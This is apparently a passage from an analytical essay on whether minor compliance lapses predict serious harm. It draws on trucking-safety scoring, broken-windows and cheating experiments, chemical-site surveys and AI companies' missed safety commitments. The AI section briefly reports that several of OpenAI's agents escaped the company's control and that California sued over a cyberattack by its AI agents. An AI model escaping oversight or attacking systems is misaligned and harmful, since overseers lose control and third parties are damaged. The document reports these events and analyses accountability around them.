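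The National Academies panel called the evidence against Driver Fitness "worrying" but thought it premature to drop the category. That seems fair, since nobody had compared firms while accounting for size, type of work and other violations together. However, if missing licences and medical certificates were a strong sign of a dangerous firm, the link should not reverse so easily. The link for unsafe driving stays positive in all of these comparisons.

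### Why small firms get false alarms

About two-thirds of the trucking firms that GAO studied had fewer than four vehicles, and 40% had just one. Inspectors see firms this small so rarely that poor results from a single day can decide their score.

Suppose that every firm in an industry is equally careful, and that any one inspection has a 20% chance of turning up a violation. The regulator flags firms with violations in more than 40% of their inspections. None of the firms deserves to stand out, but many of the small ones will:

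| Inspections per firm | Violations needed for a flag | Firms flagged by chance, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 104 |
| 5 | 3 | 58 |
| 10 | 5 | 33 |
| 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 41 | Practically none |

Chance also makes some small firms look perfect. About half of the firms with three inspections would have no violations, even though they are no more careful than the rest. Chance tends to affect a firm's violation rate less as the number of inspections grows.

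GAO found this pattern in the actual scores. Among firms with an unsafe-driving score, 96.2% of those with one vehicle were above the threshold. The share fell to 46.8% at five vehicles and 19.6% at 20. FMCSA replied that this was expected, because a small firm gets a score only after several violations. That explains why small firms with scores are worse than small firms in general, but requiring a few violations can't remove much of the effect of luck on their scores.

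The requirement also means that a firm with one truck and two inspections that found unsafe driving has no usable score, but a third violation, however minor, would probably put it straight over the threshold. GAO found that estimates of a firm's violation rate became more reliable at around 10 to 20 observations, but FMCSA would calculate a driving-hours score from as few as three inspections.

One solution is to pull the figures for small firms toward the industry average. GAO illustrated this with crash rates, using a method called empirical Bayes. If a firm has had *v* crashes with *t* vehicles, the estimated rate is

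(α + *v*) ÷ (β + *t*)

where α and β come from the records of all firms, and α ÷ β is the average rate. When *t* is small, α and β dominate and the estimate stays close to the average. When *t* is large, the firm's own record dominates. A firm with one truck and five crashes has a raw rate of 50 crashes per 10 vehicles, but GAO's estimate is only 3.35. For a firm with 100 trucks and five crashes, the raw rate and the estimate are both 0.5.

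Even after adjustment, the true rate for the firm with one truck could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5.9. An overseer of a few dozen organizations, each with a handful of deadlines a year, would face the same problem. A single late report could move an organization from the best group to the worst.

### Rare violations and individual firms

GAO also tried to find out which violations predict crashes. It recorded the violations of about 315,000 firms over two years and checked whether the firms had crashes in the following 18 months. It excluded 593 of about 750 rules because fewer than 1% of firms had broken each one, too few to analyse. Violations of only 13 of the remaining rules were linked to crashes in at least half of GAO's statistical tests, and only two had a substantial and reliable link in all of them.

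The other rules may still matter to safety. When only 30 firms break a rule, there is too little data to tell whether breaking it doubles the risk of a crash. GAO's cut-off was also strict, since 1% of 315,000 firms is more than 3,000. That is enough to look for a large difference in average crash rates, even if researchers could say little about any one firm. But the finding means that FMCSA was giving precise weights to hundreds of violations without evidence that most of those weights were right.

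FMCSA labels firms with several bad scores "high risk". GAO's reconstruction put 7,201 firms in this group. Over the next 18 months, the group had 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles, about two and a half times the rate for all the firms in the study, but 61% of its firms had no crash. GAO worried that investigators would waste time on these firms, which numbered more than 4,000. However, a firm that didn't crash may still have been high risk. A firm with one truck and the group's crash rate would have about a 92% chance of avoiding a crash for 18 months.

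GAO then tried scoring only firms with at least 20 inspections or vehicles, depending on the category. With this change, 67% of high-risk firms crashed, up from 39%, and the group accounted for 22,961 crashes instead of 12,624. But the crash rate per vehicle was almost the same, at 8.25. The new high-risk firms had an average of about 46 vehicles, compared with 21 before, so they had more chances to crash. The change did not identify trucks that were more dangerous, though choosing larger firms could still be sensible for a regulator that wants each investigation to cover as many future crashes as possible.

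Scores that identify groups of firms with higher crash rates can still be poor predictors of an individual firm's crash rate. FMCSA defended its system by noting that firms flagged for unsafe driving or driving hours had 3.0 to 3.6 times the crash rate of firms with no alerts. Critics at the bank Wells Fargo analyzed 4,600 firms with at least 25 vehicles and 50 inspections. According to GAO, they and a University of Maryland researcher found that scores usually accounted for less than about 7% of the variation in crash rates between firms.

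Both sides can be right, because crashes depend so heavily on luck that even a perfect measure of risk would leave much of the variation unexplained. At the average rate in GAO's data, a firm with 25 vehicles would average less than one crash in 18 months, and whether it has none or two is largely chance. The low percentage is a good reason against shutting a firm down because of its score, but a weaker one against using the score to decide which firms to visit first.

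### Predicting crashes or finding careless firms

The National Academies panel distinguished two purposes for a safety score. A regulator that wants to predict crashes should rely heavily on past crashes and count only violations strongly linked to future crashes. If the aim is to prevent crashes by changing how firms behave, the regulator can count a wider range of violations, as long as they reveal careless firms.

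The panel's example was a citation for "minor lights out". A dead marker light may never cause a crash, but a firm that doesn't replace its bulbs may also neglect its brakes. An investigator who visits because of the lights might get the brakes fixed. FMCSA uses this reasoning to justify counting hundreds of minor faults. The same argument could apply to a missing medical certificate.

This is the common-cause theory again. If it holds strongly enough for minor faults to identify dangerous firms, those faults will also predict crashes, so a regulator whose stated aim is prevention still has to ask whether they do. The poor results for Driver Fitness are evidence against the theory, at least for faults of that kind.

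To justify intervening as a way to prevent crashes, regulators also need evidence that it works. Among firms that FMCSA investigated in 2011, violations per inspection fell from 1.41 in the year before the investigation to 1.17 in the year after. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the agency tends to investigate firms when their records are unusually bad, and such records usually improve by themselves (regression to the mean). Firms may also have replaced faulty bulbs without changing anything else. FMCSA estimated that warning letters prevented 4,232 crashes in 2011, but it assumed that the letters caused the entire improvement.

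Another weakness of minor faults as a sign of carelessness is that, as with ships, the number recorded depends heavily on where inspections take place. Nationally, inspectors recorded about 12 lighting violations for every speeding violation, but the ratio was about 2 to 1 in Indiana and 321 to 1 in Texas. FMCSA considered adjusting for these differences and concluded that doing so would not help it find high-risk firms.

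### A reform that has not yet taken effect

The panel recommended replacing the scoring system with a model based on item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Such a model would treat a trucking firm's violations as signs of an underlying quality of the firm and use the data to estimate how informative each violation is. Fitting the model would have tested directly whether minor and serious faults have a common source. FMCSA rejected it as too complex and said it did not accurately identify firms that needed attention.

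FMCSA chose a simpler reform, announced in its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). It will combine 959 violations into 116 groups, so that a firm no longer gets a worse score because an inspector wrote up one problem in several ways. Severity weights will be 1 or 2 instead of 1 to 10, with the higher weight going mainly to violations serious enough to take a driver or vehicle off the road. In the agency's tests, firms flagged under the new method had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, a rate 10% higher than that of firms flagged under the old method. The national rate was 5.00.

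Some in the industry wanted FMCSA to separate paperwork violations from dangerous ones more sharply. The trucking company Roehl Transport proposed a weight of zero for "administrative" violations that do not contribute to crashes. The Minnesota Trucking Association asked for a separate level for administrative violations such as "form and manner" violations, which are errors in filling in a record. FMCSA kept the two-level scale. It replied that the number of violations was a strong indicator of how well a firm complied with safety rules, and that badly managed firms have violations of every kind, "regardless of each violation's level of egregiousness".

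A firm's total may still predict crashes only because it includes speeding and bad brakes, in which case removing the administrative violations would improve the prediction. FMCSA compared three simplified weighting schemes and picked the one whose flagged firms crashed most, but the notice does not report a test that left out administrative violations.

As a concession, FMCSA will raise the Driver Fitness threshold for most firms from 80 to 90. Its *Approved Changes to the SMS Methodology* says the new thresholds better reflect each category's relationship with crashes. The agency will also put firms that mainly run trucks with trailers in their own comparison group for this category, which should reduce the problem of comparing firms that do different kinds of work. A group representing independent truckers asked why FMCSA should use Driver Fitness to judge safety at all if a firm has to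 be worse than 90% of its peers before anyone acts. The agency answered that the category could still help firms correct patterns of noncompliance.

No part of the overhaul had taken effect by mid-2026. The scoring manual, FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), still used the old categories after its June revision, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* listed it among changes still to come. Nobody can yet check whether the new scores predict crashes better in practice than they did in the agency's tests.

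### When the late document contains the bad news

A firm has more control over whether it files a document on time than over whether a roadside inspector finds a missing certificate. It may have a reason to delay filing if the document would reveal a problem.

Company accounts, for example, tell lenders and suppliers whether a company can pay its debts. They may be late because the finance office is short of staff, which would make lateness a sign of carelessness. They may also be late because the directors want to hide the figures or the auditors won't approve them. In those cases the trouble causes the lateness, and the link between the two does not depend on general bad management.

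Lateness of this kind could be a much stronger signal than a missing medical certificate, but it would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies are about to fail, and half of them file their accounts late to hide it. If 10% of the healthy companies also file late for ordinary reasons, 108 companies will be late and 10 of those will fail. The likelihood ratio is 5, yet about 91% of the late filers are healthy. The warning may also come too late to be useful, since a supplier with unpaid invoices already knows the company is in trouble.

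An overseer could use a company's filing history to help distinguish carelessness from concealment. A careless company is likely to file all sorts of documents late, in good years and bad, while a company with something to hide has a reason to delay only the document that would reveal it, and may have been punctual until then. One late set of accounts from a company that has always filed on time may therefore be more worrying than the tenth from a company that is always late.

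A missing or late safety record may conceal a hazard. A truck driver who has driven for 15 hours has a reason to lose the log, and a manager whose plant has just failed a valve test has a reason to send the report late. At the Upper Big Branch mine, the official books left out hazards that managers had recorded elsewhere. When a report is missing, overseers should therefore ask what it would have contained and whether they can get the information from another source.

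## Experiments and observation of ordinary work

Records of trucks and ships can show that small violations and accidents tend to occur together, but not whether one small lapse leads to a bigger one. To test that, researchers have staged minor rule-breaking in public places and given students chances to cheat, then watched what people did next. People who see others break small rules tend to break small rules themselves, but the evidence that they go on to do anything serious is much weaker. A survey of chemical sites is more relevant to an overseer because it compares whole workplaces, including those where little went wrong.

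### Graffiti, litter and a five-euro note

In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in a magazine essay that if nobody fixes a broken window, people conclude that nobody is in charge and become bolder about committing crimes. This "broken windows" theory is criminology's nearest equivalent to the claim that small lapses lead to disasters.

Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, tested the theory with six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In each, they made it look as though other people had broken a rule, then counted how many passers-by broke a different one. To measure littering, for example, they attached flyers to the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley with no bins and watched whether the owners dropped them.

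| Staged violation | What passers-by could do | In the orderly setting | In the disorderly setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti on the alley walls | Litter | 33% of 77 | 69% of 77 |
| Bicycles locked to a fence against police orders | Walk through a closed entrance | 27% of 44 | 82% of 49 |
| Shopping carts left in a garage | Litter | 30% of 60 | 58% of 60 |
| Illegal firecrackers within earshot | Litter | 52% of 50 | 80% of 46 |
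| Graffiti on a mailbox | Steal a letter containing €5 | 13% of 71 | 27% of 60 |
| Litter around a mailbox | Steal a letter containing €5 | 13% of the same 71 | 25% of 72 |

Keizer and colleagues think that when people see others ignoring a rule, they care less about behaving properly and more about comfort or gain. If that is right, tolerance for breaking one rule can spread to another. Normalization of deviance can link late reports to skipped inspections only if tolerance spreads in this way.

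Theft is the most serious outcome in the table but has the weakest evidence. Both theft experiments compared their results with the same orderly group of 71 people, only nine of whom stole the letter. If those 71 were unusually honest, both effects are exaggerated. The litter result is also weaker than it looks. Keizer and colleagues report a 4.7% probability that chance would produce such a difference, just under the usual 5% cut-off, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 6% on the standard two-sided test.

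The experiments also show only that a place affects how people in it behave. They can't show that the people who litter are the ones who steal, and an overseer who suspects a firm because its paperwork is late is assuming something closer to that.

### Larger replications

Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, repeated the letter experiment in Munich. They dropped letters in front of two mailboxes and created disorder by attaching two wrecked bicycles to a railing. Of 540 passers-by, 13.3% stole the letter when the area was tidy and 20.4% when it was not. They also varied the amount of money showing through the envelope's window. Disorder raised the theft rate from 10.0% to 21.1% with €5, much as in Groningen, but made no difference with €100.

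They had predicted this, reasoning that people use easy clues such as litter to judge whether anyone will object when little is at stake, but think about the actual risk of punishment when the stakes are high. Each comparison involved only 90 people per condition, so the contrast between €5 and €100 is suggestive at best. If it holds, disorder should matter least for the decisions an overseer worries about most, such as whether to run a plant with its gas alarm switched off.

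The largest single test of the letter experiment, Lanfear's master's thesis *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (2017), found no effect of disorder on theft. The researchers observed 2,786 people passing mailboxes in Seattle. They left a stamped letter with a visible $5 bill on the sidewalk, and in the disorderly condition they also scattered litter and put out a sign covered in graffiti.

| What people did with the letter | Orderly (1,537 people) | Disorderly (1,249 people) |
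|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Mailed it | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Stole it | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Only 47 people stole a letter, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The margin of error for disorder's effect in Lanfear's simplest model runs from about a 40% decrease in the odds of theft to about an 85% increase, so a doubling like the one in Groningen looks unlikely.

Disorder did make people less helpful, although some may not have noticed a letter lying among litter. The fall in helping can also make disorder appear to encourage theft if researchers leave out the people who walked past. Among those who picked up a letter, 14% kept it in the orderly condition and 22% in the disorderly one, but the share of all passers-by who stole hardly changed.

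*Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker, 2017) reports 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. The effects were smaller than the original ones and varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Northeastern University (2019) reports a stronger finding by its own researchers, that disorder does not cause people to commit more crime. The effect on minor rule-breaking has held up better. In another of the Munich experiments, 54% of people littered where there was garbage on the ground, compared with 35% where there was none. But these people were copying the violation they saw, which is less surprising than committing a different one.

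### Getting away with it

Passers-by in these experiments saw violations that other people had apparently committed. A firm that files late is more like someone who has broken a small rule and got away with it. Psychologists have tested whether such people go on to break bigger rules.

*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies in which people had repeated chances to cheat. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of them, in which 73 college students solved math problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers compare each student's answers with the student's claims. The students were split into three groups that differed only in the pay for a correct answer.

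| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Students in the gradual group cheated at double the rate of the others. Members of the constant group could also have cheated in the first two rounds, so earlier chances to cheat were not enough to produce the effect. The stakes had to start low, where cheating is easy to excuse, and then rise.

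In another of the studies, 92 people had to say which side of a line had more dots, and one answer paid better whether or not it was right. Some got gradually more opportunities to cheat over 50 rounds, while others got them suddenly in the last five. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data to see how many ended up giving the better-paid answer every time. Twelve people in the gradual group did (26.1%), compared with three in the abrupt group (6.5%). The difference is large, but the counts are small.

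*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, by contrast, reports four bribery experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance immediately than after committing minor corruption. In the first, with 86 students, the odds of severe corruption were 4.82 times higher when the opportunity came abruptly, according to Jacobs in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*.

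The two sets of results may differ because the tasks do. A student who overclaims on math problems can cheat a little more each round without ever taking a big step, whereas a severe bribe is a single large and obvious one. Letting a plant's reports slip from three days late to two weeks late resembles the overclaiming, while deciding to disable an alarm resembles the bribe. If this explanation is right, small lapses may well grow into more or longer lapses of the same kind, but we can't assume that they lead people to commit substantive violations.

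In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They argue that organizations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because people judge near misses as successes. In one experiment, they gave participants data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about a near miss, so that they could attribute any difference between the groups' decisions to that paragraph. Near misses can make people take more risk or less, and *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when each happens.

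This research supports one claim in the theory of normalization of deviance, that people can misread a good outcome as proof of safety. It applies best to damaged booster seals and skipped valve tests, where luck was involved. A late report usually isn't a near miss, because nothing was about to go wrong. Managers who file three days late and see no harm are right to conclude that the delay was harmless.

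### Pressure as a common cause

One of the experiments that Reeck and Ariely reanalysed supports the common-cause theory. Before each of four rounds of the dots task, 89 people played a slot machine that was rigged so that some always won $2.50 and others always lost it. In the first round, 38% of the losers and 19% of the winners started cheating continuously. By the fourth round, the figures were 66% and 26%.

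The researchers assigned people to win or lose at random, so the losses caused the extra cheating. The losers may have felt short of money or unfairly treated. In a firm, cost-cutting could have a similar effect on many duties at once, as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict. But the experiment measured only one kind of misconduct, so it can't show that pressure makes the same people both file late and neglect repairs.

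### Does enforcing small rules prevent larger harms?

In the mid-1990s, New York City's mayor and police commissioner adopted an enforcement campaign based on broken windows theory. The city removed graffiti, swept the streets and cleared signs of vandalism. Petty crime fell, and cities around the world copied the approach. But Keizer and colleagues, whose results favour the theory, say there is little evidence that this policing contributed to the fall. Lanfear reports that critics blame aggressive policing of minor offences for targeting poor minorities and damaging people's view of the justice system.

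Enforcement against disorder would do little to reduce crime if both had the same underlying cause. Lanfear describes a 1999 study in which the sociologists Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush measured disorder from video footage of streets and surveyed residents about whether their neighbours would step in to stop trouble. Neighbourhoods with more disorder had more crime, but after accounting for residents' willingness to step in, the researchers found no direct link between the two except for robbery. On this view, weak social control leads to both disorder and crime, and removing the disorder wouldn't make residents more likely to step in.

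Critics of that study replied that disorder may itself weaken social control, because frightened residents stay indoors. If so, holding social control constant hides part of the harm that disorder does. Comparing firms of equal management quality carries the same risk. If sloppy paperwork leaves managers less informed and so worse at managing, the comparison will understate the harm it does.

One small experiment suggests that showing people a record of their own choices can reduce cheating, even without a threat of punishment. Reeck and Ariely had 79 people do the dots task for pay. Between trials, half saw how much they had earned so far, and half saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right". Of those who saw their earnings, 45.0% ended up cheating continuously, compared with 10.3% of those who saw their answer counts.

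That result is encouraging for records that show people their own behavior, such as a running list of overdue valve tests on a control-room wall. It is less relevant to reports that a compliance office sends to a regulator and the maintenance crew never sees.

The cleanest way to test enforcement in workplaces is to choose at random which sites are inspected, or how strictly. The windy days in the Gulf of Mexico did this for oil platforms, but on too small a scale to settle whether tougher enforcement prevents accidents. Random selection also does not separate the effects of different rules, because an inspector who demands the missing log also gets the guard put back on the machine. If injuries fell after random inspections, that would show that inspections work, but not whether the missing log had caused injuries, reflected poor management or done neither. To find out, a regulator would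 have to enforce only the paperwork rules at some randomly chosen sites and see whether injuries fell there too.

### From sidewalks to factories

These experiments are hard to apply to organizations, partly because Keizer and colleagues made their graffiti and firecrackers almost impossible to miss. The clerk and the regulator know about a late filing, but the crew repairing a pump probably does not, so the late filing can hardly weaken the crew's respect for rules. Lapses that everyone on site can see, such as a cancelled fire drill, are more likely to have that effect.

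The cheating experiments also concern deliberate dishonesty for personal gain, so their results are more relevant to an engineer who signs off checks that nobody did than to an overloaded engineer who forgets the monthly report. The overloaded engineer gains nothing by forgetting and has nothing to rationalize.

The math students also went through only three rounds of problems, while habits in a plant develop over years. The effect could be stronger in organizations, since colleagues see each other break rules every day and new recruits learn from them. It could also be weaker, because workers in a plant, unlike passers-by, are supervised, trained and audited.

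Even if disorder affected factory crews as strongly as it affected theft in Groningen, it would be only a modest warning sign. Suppose half of all crews work among visible small violations, and 27% of those crews skip a valve test, compared with 13% of the others. About 68% of the crews that skip the test would then be working among visible violations, but so would 46% of the crews that do the test. The likelihood ratio for skipping a test is therefore about 1.5. The ratio for an explosion would probably be lower, since most skipped tests do no harm.

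### Housekeeping at 62 chemical sites

In *Leading and lagging* (2010), Payne, Bergman and colleagues studied whole workplaces. In 2007, a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals asked employees how far they agreed with 12 statements about safety, such as "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site." The researchers averaged the answers at each of 62 sites, from 7,728 employees in total, and compared each site's average with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after.

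A correlation of −1 would mean that better ratings always went with fewer incidents, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table gives the strongest results, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| Employees' view of the site | Incident | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good housekeeping | Smaller releases | −0.26* | −0.28* |
| Good housekeeping | Larger releases | −0.28* | −0.42* |
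| Good housekeeping | Smaller fires and explosions | −0.40* | −0.44* |
| Good housekeeping | Larger fires and explosions | −0.34* | −0.08 |
| Problems promptly corrected | Larger releases | −0.27* | −0.29* |
| Problems promptly corrected | Smaller fires and explosions | −0.35* | −0.34* |
| Systems prevent large backlogs | Larger releases | −0.29* | −0.25 |

Housekeeping ratings provide the best evidence in this group of studies that small problems can predict worse ones. Tidier sites had fewer releases and small fires over the following year. The correlation between housekeeping ratings and small fires was −0.44, so the ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in small fires between sites. Views about backlogs, by contrast, were significantly related only to past releases.

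The similar figures for the two years suggest that some sites were persistently worse than others, as the common-cause theory requires. But managers already know which sites had fires last year, so the survey adds little warning if housekeeping mostly reflects that history. The correlations can't show whether it does. Employees who remember a fire may also rate their site as badly kept because of it.

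Untidiness might cause some of the incidents directly. Payne and colleagues point out that a clean workplace has fewer hazards and makes faults easier to spot, so housekeeping, unlike a filing date, is not purely procedural. The correlations also don't account for the size of each site.

Some of the results could also be flukes. The researchers calculated 288 correlations, of which 15 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 14 on average. However, 14 of the 15 involve housekeeping or prompt correction and all of them run in the expected direction, whereas chance results would normally be more scattered. This pattern is less reassuring than it would be if the incident counts were independent. The company counted a fire that damaged property as both a fire and property damage, so one unlucky site can affect several correlations at once.

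The incidents were mostly minor. Fires in the smaller category each did less than $10,000 of damage, and Payne and colleagues had to leave out the company's most severe category because such incidents were so rare. The study therefore can't show whether untidy sites are more likely to have a disaster. The larger fires were the incidents closest to a disaster, and they had no significant link with the previous year's housekeeping.

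The survey item most like a paperwork lapse was about whether the site had systems to prevent out-of-date drawings, the diagrams that show how a plant is built. Its correlations with the various incidents ranged from −0.21 to 0.14, and none was significant. But 62 sites are too few to rule out a weak link. If the true correlation were −0.2, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three.

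## Which safety commitments AI companies have missed

AI companies are harder to compare than the 62 chemical sites that Payne and colleagues studied, where employees at every site answered the same questions. Only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, and each wrote its own. The number of commitments a company seems to have missed therefore depends on how much it promised, how clearly it worded its promises and how closely anyone checked.

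### Promises to governments and the public

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people probe their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
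- reward outsiders who find security flaws
- help people identify AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can do
- study AI's risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change.

The first seven companies limited their commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies that joined in September limited theirs to models more powerful than their own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that no one set up a way to check what the companies did.

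At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US AI companies promised to maintain safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. These frameworks mostly consist of if-then rules. For instance, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

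### What California made binding

California gave some of these promises legal force with the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. The largest developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to the website TensorFeed, before deploying a model, a developer must also publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

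SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. California could penalize a developer for missing a deadline it set for itself, while a competitor that set no deadline would not face that penalty. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, sees this flexibility as arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

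A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the company's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and says it sets out risk tiers without binding safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wants to keep the RSP focused on the worst risks and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic could break a promise in the RSP without breaking the law.

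Regulators may also find other laws easier to use. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

### Who checks, and how

Wang and colleagues produced the most systematic assessment of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

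The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so it doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. Companies have security reasons not to describe how they guard their weights, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores mainly measure how well companies document their work in public, rather than what they do internally.

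The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks experts to grade AI companies. Seven experts graded nine companies in July 2026, according to Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ and that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. A panel with other views might have graded the same conduct differently.

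The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog for which Gallagher writes, follows individual promises through its Watchtower site, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Like accident investigators, the people who run the site look hardest where they suspect a problem, and a list of violations leaves out the promises companies kept. Companies also check themselves. Anthropic has an officer responsible for the RSP, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

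None of these trackers fully accounts for how many commitments each company has made. A company that misses two of 100 specific commitments has more lapses for critics to find than one that misses one of five, even though its failure rate is a tenth as high. Anthropic is involved in more of the disputes described below than any other company, but it also ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index.

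### Late tests and late documents

The smallest of these lapses was in 2024, when Anthropic finished tests three days late. The company responded partly by extending the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. Under the new rule, the same tests would have been nearly three months early.

In the same self-review, Anthropic found that it had replaced some of its tests of models' ability to work autonomously, although the old policy could be read as requiring it to update the policy first. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. The tracking problem is more informative than the three-day lapse because poor tracking could affect any of the company's commitments. Outsiders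 might never have learned of either if Anthropic had not disclosed them, so honest reporting made its record look worse.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety report on it nearly a month later, without mentioning outside testing. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after the release. In an update to the report, Google said it had used outside testers but did not name them.

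The publication date alone doesn't show whether Google had finished its risk assessment before the release. If it had, and took a month to write it up, the late report was only a paperwork lapse. Otherwise, Google released the model before completing a check it had promised, since the Seoul commitments call for companies to assess risks before deployment.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, was late with its whole framework. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself. This kind of delay can hide other lapses. Until a company has written down its limits, nobody can show that one of its models has exceeded them.

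### Disputed readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, in case it acted against its developers' intentions, according to Gallagher. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

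OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so under its interpretation the safeguards might never be required, even when a model has that ability.

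A dispute with Google the same month was about the facts. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

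A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that users had access to it for a week while the published evaluations covered only its predecessor. The timing fits that inference but doesn't prove it. If Google did run the further evaluations before launch, then at most it failed to publish them.

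The dispute with the clearest legal stakes began in September 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in a tier for each category, with different safeguards for different tiers. But it published no tier assignments for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

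OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, a notable gap in a year when several of OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control.

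As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outsider can see that a document is missing but not whether the company did the work behind it. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would leave only the question of whether it had to publish them. If it never assessed loss of control, it skipped a check on a serious danger. California could resolve much of the dispute by asking OpenAI for its internal assessments.

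### xAI's limit on dishonesty

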